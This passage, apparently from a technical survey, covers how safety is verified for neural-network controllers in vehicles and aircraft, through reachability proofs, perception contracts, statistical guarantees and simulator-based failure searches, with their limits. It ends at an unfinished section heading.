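The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. On the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, CORA finished in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, leaving a trillionth of its original volume.

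The cart-pole system has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so error can build up over 500 steps in a ten-second run. CORA proved the property after its developers shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each dimension, or about 2.6% of its volume.

For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's calculated set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The starting set may matter just as much. At the corner of that set nearest the other spacecraft, the speed limit is 0.403 and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so even a slight overestimate prevents a proof. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the starting speeds in each direction.

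Between 2025 and 2026, the returning tools became faster on some problems but settled essentially the same cases. For example, JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but docking remained unsolved. On this evidence, closed-loop reachability is practical for small controllers over a few seconds, and a year of work did little to extend those limits.

The navigation benchmark has two networks that steer the same robot around the same obstacle. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole sets of states so that small uncertainties matter less. CORA took 412 seconds to complete the system proof with the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds with the robust one. Training for robustness made the proof about 180 times faster, even though robustness was not the safety property in either case.

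### Certificates

A *barrier certificate* can replace the step-by-step calculation. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ when the network is in control, the developer proves that

$$h(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; h(x') \le 0.$$

The system can then never enter the unsafe states. In the crosswind example, $h$ could be the larger of the last two distances from the centre, minus 3. In the cruise-control example, $c^2/(2B) - p$ serves as $h$.

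A *Lyapunov function* is a certificate of stability. It is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. Engineers can use one to show that a pendulum comes to rest upright, which a barrier certificate does not establish.

Network verifiers are useful here because both conditions must hold for every state in a region, and the next state depends on the network's output. Researchers often train a second network as the certificate. The verifier must then handle both networks and the equations of motion in a single, usually nonlinear query.

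This had not scaled far by 2024. Teuber and colleagues found that, among continuous-time controllers, researchers had verified such certificates only for single-layer linear ones, and that some published work did not verify them at all. An unverified certificate may fail at states that nobody sampled. Teuber and colleagues suggest that N³V could verify these certificates, but they had not tried it.

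### How much rests on the model

A critic can reply that all these proofs connect the network's property to safety only through a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and that model may be wrong.

Whether the single pendulum meets its requirement depends on the assumed timing of the controller, even when the network and the pendulum stay the same. In the competition, most tools model a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output until the next reading. One tool, immrax, cannot represent this and models a controller that reacts continuously. With the 0.05-second readings, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles within half a second and stays there for the next half second. With the continuous controller, a simulated run reaches that range too late. An assessor who received either result without the timing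 assumption would not know whether it applied to the real machine.

The cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues makes the more worrying assumption that the car ahead never changes speed. This excludes sudden braking, the hazard most drivers would think of first. The ARCH-COMP version includes it, but only for five seconds. The braking strength of 100 would also be about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds. These choices are reasonable for demonstrating a method, but a proof that relies on them would be of little use for a production car.

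The model doesn't have to match reality exactly, though, because its assumptions are limits rather than exact values. The crosswind proof covers every pattern of wind that changes by at most 1 per step. A developer can allow for errors in the equations of motion in the same way. Suppose the car may end up as much as 0.1 metres from its predicted position at each step. Repeating the derivation with this error adds 0.2 to the bound, 0.1 for the current step and 0.1 for the one before. The proof still holds if the network's tolerance is reduced from 1.25 to 1.05.

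Such allowances can cover only a limited amount of uncertainty. If wind and sensor errors use up nearly 3 metres, no network can be trained to stay within what remains. In a reachability calculation, every extra uncertainty also makes the sets grow faster. Allowances don't help with anything the model omits, such as ice or a second car.

The objection that a proof depends on a model applies to simulated tests too, so it is no reason to prefer them. But it can help the assessor decide what further evidence to request. In the crosswind case, that would be measurements of real gusts, sensor errors, and how far the car's movement differs from what the equations predict. Engineers can collect all of these without examining the network's internals.

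The networks in these examples all receive physical quantities such as positions and speeds. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not easily extend to computer vision.

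## Joining proofs to networks that read camera images

The crosswind proof relies on a sensor whose reading is always within 0.25 metres of the car's true position. If a camera and a neural network replace that sensor, the proof needs a similar guarantee about them, for instance that the estimated position is within 0.5 metres of the true one. A network verifier cannot supply this guarantee, because it relates the network's output to pixel values, not to the car's true position.

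Nobody can define every picture a camera might take from a given position, so proofs about image networks cover small sets of images around particular photographs. For example, *From Decoupled to Coupled* verifies a network that locates specific points on a parked aircraft. Each proof covers one photograph, some altered copies of it, and every blend of these images.

### The taxiing aircraft

Several research groups have tried to close this gap for TaxiNet, a network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground. A camera on the wing photographs the runway or taxiway ahead. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $p$, in metres, and the angle between its heading and the centreline, $\theta$, in degrees. Conventional software then sets the steering angle $\phi$. In the version that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied in *Verification of Image-based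 Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the rule is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

where the hats mark the network's estimates. (Sydney Katz, who led this study, is not the Katz who built Reluplex.)

The rule can be used to calculate how far estimation errors move the aircraft sideways. Once the aircraft settles on a steady course, both $\phi$ and the true $\theta$ are zero. If the network always overestimates the heading by 10 degrees but gets the position right, then $0.74\,p = -4.4$, and the aircraft settles 5.9 metres to one side of the centreline. The runway extends 10 metres either side of the centreline, so the aircraft stays on it, but a constant heading error of 17 degrees would take it off. A constant position error of 0.5 metres shifts the aircraft by 0.5 metres. Real errors change from picture to picture, so a proof has to cover every sequence of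 errors that might occur.

### Calculating which errors the aircraft can tolerate

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They calculate the condition that the network's estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. They call this condition the *weakest assumption*. Any network that satisfies it keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and any that violates it can lead to an unsafe state.

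To keep the calculation finite, they divide the position into three ranges (left, middle and right) and the heading into three (left, ahead and right). The controller has three commands: turn left, turn right or go straight. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand range and also points to the right. Only a left turn keeps it safe, and three of the nine possible estimates produce one:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading | Command | Safe? |
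|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Turn left | Yes |
| Right | Ahead | Turn left | Yes |
| Middle | Right | Turn left | Yes |
| Any of the other six combinations | | Go straight or turn right | No |

Two of the three acceptable estimates are wrong, but they do no harm because the controller responds as it would to the right one.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it mistakes one range for another. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes, their figures imply that in this situation the network gets both ranges right only about 31% of the time but triggers the necessary left turn about 74% of the time. Accuracy alone would therefore understate how well the network does this job, but a 26% chance of an unsafe command is still far too high.

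The aircraft doesn't know its true position during operation, so the researchers derive a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. They use it as a runtime monitor, which stops the system when the sequence violates the assumption. A separate tool confirms that, with this monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never breaks its limits, whatever the network does.

The monitor has seven states, which match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The starting position is known and each command always has the same effect, so the monitor can in effect track the aircraft from the commands alone. On a real taxiway, a gust or a slippery patch could move the aircraft into a different range without the monitor detecting it. The proof covers every possible error by the network, but it assumes the motion model is right.

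It also doesn't show how often the aircraft will have to stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the error rates from the images to calculate the probability that the network violates the assumption at some point in a run. This probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In the model, a monitored aircraft with this network would be safe largely because it kept stopping.

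### Learning a contract from pictures

A *perception contract* lists, for each true state of the system, the estimates that the network may return. The system must stay safe whenever the estimates are on the list, which engineers can prove without any images. The network's estimates must also be on the list, which engineers can test but not prove.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) build such lists for a car that follows a lane using LaneNet, a published lane-detection network. They divide the car's possible positions and headings into regions. For each region, they fit a simple formula to the network's typical estimates, including any consistent bias, and then calculate how far an estimate can differ from the formula before the car could break its invariant. They prove that the car stays in its lane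 if every estimate falls within that distance.

To find out whether the real estimates do, they tested at least 300 simulated pictures per region. If a share $\hat q$ of $N$ independent test pictures fits the contract, then with 90% confidence the true share is at least

$$\hat q - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2N}},$$

which is $\hat q - 0.062$ for 300 pictures. Even if all 300 fit, this formula guarantees only 93.8%. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the figure as the probability that the car is safe, because the test pictures may not represent the conditions on a real road.

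The contracts fitted worst when the car was centred in its lane and pointing straight ahead, which is the safest position. The invariant required that the car's tracking error never increase, and when the error is nearly zero, almost any misjudgement increases it. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by allowing small increases near the centre.

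Their method learns the contract in a loop. One program proposes a set of rules that admits every safe estimate in the training data. Another searches for an estimate that the rules admit but that would break the invariant, and the first program then revises the rules. With 24,144 training pictures and the car's speed varying between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, the most detailed version of the method found a contract for all 40 regions. When the second program finds only false alarms, the researchers accept the contract, although they acknowledge they have not technically proved it safe.

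In 10 of those 40 regions, LaneNet produced unsafe estimates from some training images. It often fails when the car is at the edge of the road and the camera points away from the lane, and the controller then drives the car off the road. The contracts for these regions exclude the unsafe estimates, so LaneNet violates them. The proof shows only that a network that met the contracts would keep the car in its lane. An assessor who receives a proved contract therefore also needs the particular network's test results for each region.

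Later researchers have used contracts for more than analysis before deployment. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, look for the range of conditions, such as lighting, in which an automated landing system remains stable. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts to correct a car's cruise control while it drives. They use the contract to work out every true state that could have produced the network's estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. For example, if the estimate is consistent with any distance from 20 to 30 metres, the car would behave as if the vehicle ahead were 20 metres away.

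Miao and colleagues tried this in 45 simulated scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and lengthened the corrected journeys by 2.8% on average. The safety argument depends on sets of possible states that a second network had learned from data. Miao and colleagues suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 scenarios because these sets did not always contain the true state.

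### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues define the set of pictures by training another neural network to generate them. This generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a painted centreline dash is visible. It produces a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels, the input size of their version of the taxiing network. Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which existing verifiers can handle.

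One analysis divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach from each. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small area around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The method gave no guarantee for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

This system proof includes an image network, but it covers only pictures that the generator can draw. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. They rejected another generator that appeared to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof using that generator would have been just as valid mathematically, but it would have left out the dashes.

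To check the generator they used, Katz and colleagues calculated how far each training picture was from the nearest picture the generator could produce. Most were close, but an exact match is unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof covers almost none of the real pictures. If a verifier also proved local robustness, meaning that the steering stays acceptable for every picture within some distance of a generated one, the proof would cover the real pictures within that distance. Katz and colleagues leave this combination to future work. The combined proof would still not cover conditions missing from the training pictures, such as snow or darkness.

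*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) replaces the learned generator with an explicit geometric calculation of how the camera image changes with the system's state. This removes the doubt about what a generator has learned, but someone has to describe the scene geometrically, which is difficult for a busy road.

The calculations are also hard to scale up, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) show in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They joined a generator to an emergency-braking network that makes 20 decisions per second, and divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A calculation that advances one decision at a time could not prove any cell safe, even one with the car almost stationary 60 metres from the obstacle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres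 in one step, but if it crosses into the next cell, the method treats that whole cell as reachable. Repeating this at every step expands the calculated set until it reaches the obstacle.

The researchers proved 2,669 cells safe by treating three decisions as one large network. Simulations had found another 3,463 unsafe, leaving 3,868 undecided. When the researchers slowed the controller to five decisions per second, only 3.5% of the cells remained undecided, but the car braked slightly worse. A developer who chose the slower controller for the sake of the proof would therefore make the car slightly more dangerous, even though it was better verified.

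The braking study also tightly limited the extra numbers that represent the surroundings in its generator. They could vary by only 0.01 in either direction, compared with 0.8 for the taxiing aircraft, so pictures from the same distance presumably look almost identical. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated pictures does not guarantee safety in the real world.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same effect of decision frequency on the taxiing aircraft:

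| Steering decisions per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells calculated to be safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

More frequent decisions usually improve steering, so the fall to zero reflects the method rather than the aircraft. For continuous steering, the researchers replaced the joined network in each cell with a straight-line formula and an allowance for error, which they estimated from samples. They then used verifiers to try to prove that the allowances were large enough. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers could neither prove nor refute this, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours for a query. In a few other cells, the real error exceeded the allowance by about 5%. Widening every allowance by 10% reduced the safe share only to 83%. For most cells, that result still depends on samples, even though checking the allowances is a purely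 mathematical problem that involves no real pictures.

### Putting error probabilities into a proof

Another approach is to allow for some network errors and measure how often they occur, using a standard statistical method called *conformal prediction*. Suppose a developer takes 999 pictures from accurately surveyed positions and ranks the network's errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 0.5 metres, the error on a new picture from the same conditions will be at most 0.5 metres with a probability of at least 99%, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Engineers can then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway as long as no error exceeds 0.5 metres.

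The 99% applies to one picture, but the aircraft relies on many. If each picture has a probability $q$ of a larger error and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a run of $n$ pictures is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and 100 pictures, this is 63%. To bring it down to 1%, the developer needs $q$ to be about 0.0001, and the ranking method then requires at least 9,999 measured pictures.

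Errors in successive pictures are rarely independent, however, since glare or a skid mark can spoil several in a row. Suppose the aircraft can cope with isolated bad estimates but leaves the runway after three in succession. If errors are independent and affect 1% of pictures, this happens in at most about one run in 10,000. If glare instead spoils every picture in one run out of 100, the error rate per picture is still 1%, but the aircraft leaves the runway in one run out of 100. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk of leaving the runway by a factor of about 100. It also overstates the chance of at least one bad picture in a run, giving 63% instead of 1%.

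Adding up the probabilities of a bad estimate avoids this problem if the proof requires every estimate to be good. If each of 100 pictures has a 0.0001 chance of a bad estimate, the chance of any bad estimate is at most 1%, even if the errors cluster. Alternatively, the developer can rank whole runs by their largest error, from smallest to largest. With 999 recorded runs, the largest error in a new run will be no greater than the 990th value with 99% probability, even if pictures within a run depend on each other. This second method needs far more driving, and the developer has to repeat it after changing the controller, because the aircraft will then see different pictures.

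Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn contracts of this probabilistic kind. For each estimate, their method produces a set that contains the true value with high probability, and they applied it to the vision system of a small drone. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a guarantee for the whole system, and then checks whether the guarantee remains valid where the system will operate, because error rates from one airport may not hold at another. The model draws a new environmental condition at every time step. If those draws are independent, the model does not account for glare that lasts for several pictures.

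### Combining tests and proofs in one guarantee

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of evidence in *ScenicProver*, a tool that calculates a single probability for the whole system and records which evidence supports which part. Seshia, whose agenda recommended specifying the whole system first, is one of its developers.

Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, because it equals one of their readings or lies between them. This holds whatever the network outputs,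 and they can prove it in the proof assistant Lean.

The developer then needs to test perception only in the remaining conditions. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 3,000 successful tests of the whole system would show a failure rate below 0.1%. If the proof covers 80% of the cases the car will meet, the developer can run all 3,000 tests on the other 20%. If those tests all succeed, they show a failure rate below 0.1% in those cases, or 0.02% overall. Vin and colleagues report that their approach gave stronger guarantees than whole-system testing for the same computing budget, for both the brake and a drone.

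The result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, the realism of the simulator and the estimate of how often each condition occurs. The proved part remains valid after any change to the network, so a developer who retrains the network has to repeat only the tests.

### How much is still proof

All of these methods rely on data or an assumption to link the real world to the network's estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues come closest to avoiding this because their monitor tolerates any estimate, but they depend on an exact model of the aircraft's motion.

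The crosswind proof also needed measurements of gusts and sensor errors, so some reliance on data is normal in engineering. But an engineer can usually explain physically why a conventional sensor's error stays within a limit and what conditions would change that. Nobody can yet do this for a large vision network, whose error may jump because of a shadow that no test picture contained.

A proof is worth having even if the developer can test the whole aircraft, because it makes those tests more informative. A taxi run that ends safely is one successful test of the aircraft. With a contract and a survey instrument, the developer can also check the estimate from each of the run's 100 pictures and find unacceptable estimates that happened to do no harm. These 100 results count for less than 100 independent tests, because neighbouring pictures are similar.

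Data on this scale still cannot support the failure rates that aviation demands. Even if the taxiing network had made no unacceptable estimates on the 11,108 images, and the images were independent, we could only be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1 in 3,700 images. At one image per second, that allows almost one error per hour, while the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. A proof can make up part of the difference by showing that single errors are harmless or, as with the median of three sensors, that the network's estimate often doesn't matter.

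## Searching the whole system for failures

Instead of proving a property of the network, a developer could spend the same time and money searching the whole system for failures, which is called falsification. Researchers have found serious faults this way in the taxiing aircraft, a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft and a self-driving car. An assessor therefore has good reason to ask for such a search, but it is much harder to decide what to conclude if the search finds nothing.

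### The search loop

The developer first describes a family of scenarios. For example, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, and the pedestrian sets off between 7 and 15 seconds after the car. The search program then simulates one scenario after another, with the real driving software in control, until a margin score falls below zero.

The simplest search chooses each scenario at random. The cross-entropy method instead runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores, and draws the next batch mostly from similar ones. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) introduces a search that uses conflicts between road users to find a broader range of collisions when testing driving systems.

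The search needs a simulator and a requirement for the whole system, but not the network's weights or a definition of a pedestrian. The simulator places the pedestrian in the scene, so it can calculate the pedestrian's exact distance from the car.

### Why the taxiing aircraft left the runway

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures in TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system. They described the scenarios in Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a range of scenes and how likely each one is. The VerifAI toolkit chose scenes from this range, ran them in a flight simulator and scored the results.

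Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers let it start up to 8 metres away, so they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. If $c(t)$ is the distance from the centreline, the score is

$$\text{score} = \min_{10 \le t \le 30}\,\bigl(1.5 - c(t)\bigr).$$

Each scenario also set the aircraft's heading and position along the runway, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Boeing did not tell the people running the search which pictures it had used to train the network, so they could not target conditions missing from those pictures.

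Random testing was enough to find faults in this system. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway in 9% of runs. These figures don't estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included a wide variety of starting positions and weather.

To explain the faults, the researchers plotted VerifAI's table of every scenario and its score. The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway at around 1,350 to 1,500 metres, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

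They then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run met the requirement, so the network, not the steering software, had caused all the failures.

A network verifier would probably not have found these faults. A shadow changes far more of the picture than a local robustness query allows, and an image generator trained on one 200-metre stretch of runway, like the one in the proof by Katz and colleagues, would probably never produce an image of an intersection.

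Fremont and colleagues next used the simulator to make new training pictures. They kept the size of the training set the same, so any improvement came from the choice of pictures:

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the scenarios | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the scenarios | 83% | 0.6% |
| More pictures near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

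The last network did better at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway it did worse than the other two retrained networks. In another attempted repair, the researchers took the network with the 82% success rate and trained it further with 20% more pictures, all of the intersection. Its success rate fell to 73%. Adding 20% more general pictures instead raised it to 85%. A developer who reran only the old failures after a repair like this could easily miss the decline.

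Even the best network failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Looking for the likeliest collision

Failures are rarer in a mature system, and the ones with the worst margin scores may be of little interest. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid that crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most probable failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the drone system ACAS Xu, in the version that advises pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend.

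The search program influences how the simulated pilots fly when they have no advice to follow. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator is too complicated to control piece by piece, so the program chooses the seeds for its random-number generators instead. For each encounter the program receives the reward

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if the aircraft nearly collide,} \\ -d & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

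where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of what the pilots do at time $t$, $R$ is a bonus and $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among near collisions, the likeliest sequence of events earns the most. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Lee and colleagues had only a compiled copy of ACAS X, so they could not see how it worked inside. They still found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to react. The pilot then climbed as advised, but by then the other aircraft was above.

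Some three-aircraft encounters exposed a coordination problem. The systems exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. Nobody could have found this by checking the advice to one aircraft at a time. The development team already knew about the problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

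The 18% measures how often the search succeeded, not how often aircraft nearly collide. Each search started with two aircraft already positioned so that a near collision was likely, then looked for ways of flying that would cause one. In about six million random simulated encounters, a later prototype had about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. For the 82 encounters in which the search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had missed it.

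They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace. They searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and found 28 near collisions. The reverse search, with the same settings, found 39. ACAS X was also safer overall in random simulations, but the directed search gave the developers specific encounters in which it does worse than TCAS. In some of these, TCAS avoided the near collision by alerting the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts later partly to spare pilots unnecessary warnings, so the developers had to weigh the benefit of earlier alerts against the extra warnings.

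### What a search without failures supports

Clean runs can support a claim about the failure rate if the developer draws them at random from the conditions that the machine will meet in service. Suppose each run independently fails with probability $\theta$. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-\theta)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5%:

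$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95% confidence limit of $3/n$ mentioned earlier for the brake with three sensors. For 10,000 runs without a failure, it is 0.03%. If one run had failed, the limit would rise to about $4.7/n$.

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand simulators running ten times faster than real time would need more than three years, and the developer would have to start again after retraining the network. The target for cars is less extreme, but *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that demonstrating a human-like fatality rate would still take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

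To draw runs from real conditions, the developer has to know the *operational profile*, which is how likely each situation is in service. This profile changes over time, for example when a city builds new roads or starts roadworks, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*.

A directed search gives no such limit. The program uses earlier results to choose scenarios that look dangerous, so the runs are neither representative nor independent. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from ten thousand directed runs without a failure, though they may well be more reassuring than ten thousand random ones.

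*Importance sampling* solves this problem if the developer knows how likely the tests were to include each scenario. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests. Each failure then counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose that 1% of taxi runs cross the intersection, but the developer puts half of 1,000 test runs there. Each failure at the intersection then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If 100 of those 500 runs fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. Random testing would have put only about ten runs at the intersection, so importance sampling measures the failure rate there much better. But it saves effort only where the developer already suspects a problem. The rest of the runway gets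 only 500 runs, so by the $3/n$ rule the failure rate there could still be 0.6%, which would bring the overall rate to about 0.8%.

Zhao and colleagues show that whether a directed search finds a fault more reliably than random testing depends on how often each method hits the fault. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one real run out of 1,000. The chance that 500 random runs all miss it is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. If a directed search hits the fault in one run out of 100, the chance that 500 runs all miss it drops below 1%. But if the search concentrates on the wrong scenarios and hits the fault in only one run out of 10,000, that chance rises to 95%.

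Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the machine much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search could find dozens of faults like these, and repairing them all would make little difference.

### When the simulator is wrong

These searches all took place in simulators, which can miss failures that happen in reality or produce failures that do not. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first error *false confidence* and the second a *false alarm*.

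Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for both with a real car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They built a detailed copy of a test track in a simulator and tried 1,294 variations of the pedestrian's movements. In 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They then chose seven variations and ran them 23 times on the real track with a dummy:

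| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five runs in the top left cell. If real failures are about as rare as simulated ones, eight randomly chosen track runs would most likely have produced no failures. The simulator was therefore very useful for choosing what to try on the track.

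The simulator was a less reliable guide to what was safe. It wrongly predicted that one of 15 runs would be safe, and in that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Nearly all of the variations passed in simulation, so if one in 15 of those would fail on the track, there would be about 85 such failures, compared with about 16 real failures among the 26 or so variations that failed in simulation. Most of the real failures would then be among the variations that the simulator passed. The true rate is probably below one in 15, because ten of the 15 runs used variations that the researchers had picked for being close to a failure, but 15 runs are too few to tell.

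Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. It could not start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a timer ran out. Across five repeats of one variation, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. But when the researchers fed the timings recorded on the track into the simulator, the car's simulated path still differed from its real one. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

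False alarms can be much more common than they were on this track. Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other cars follow the same paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car slows down where the recorded one did not, the car behind drives into it. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving networks in 656 episodes with replayed traffic, and in the same episodes with traffic that reacts. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Collisions that were its fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that could easily be chance. So nearly two-thirds of the collisions in replayed traffic were not the tested car's fault, and almost all of those came from the way the simulator handled other cars.

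The simulated images can also cause failures. *AETHER* reconstructs its camera images from recordings of real streets. Even along the recorded route, one network scored 0.38 for detecting other road users on real images and 0.27 on reconstructed ones. Li and colleagues flag the moments when the car has strayed too far from that route for the images to be trustworthy. With reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at other times. Some of these may still be false alarms, because the flag only compares reconstructed images with other reconstructed images. Li and colleagues also say they have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

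Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated failure rate and one measured on the road into chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the road runs, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first and leaves the simulator's bias unchanged. Three billion simulated hours without a failure would therefore put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but the developer would still need evidence from real roads to relate that bound to the car's failure rate on the road.

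Zhao and colleagues suggest checking simulated estimates against real ones from a limited number of road tests. This works for fairly common events such as near misses. But if failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so even a poor simulator's estimates will appear to match it.

Such evidence is scarce. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests and found that only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. They ask for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report every combination of pass and fail, as the track study did on a small scale.

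Aircraft developers also check their simulations with flight tests. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), cost and safety limit scripted flight tests to a few encounters, but the tests still reveal problems with the system and the testing methods. The version of ACAS X for large aircraft also went through nine months of trial flights across the United States.

### How a search compares with a component proof

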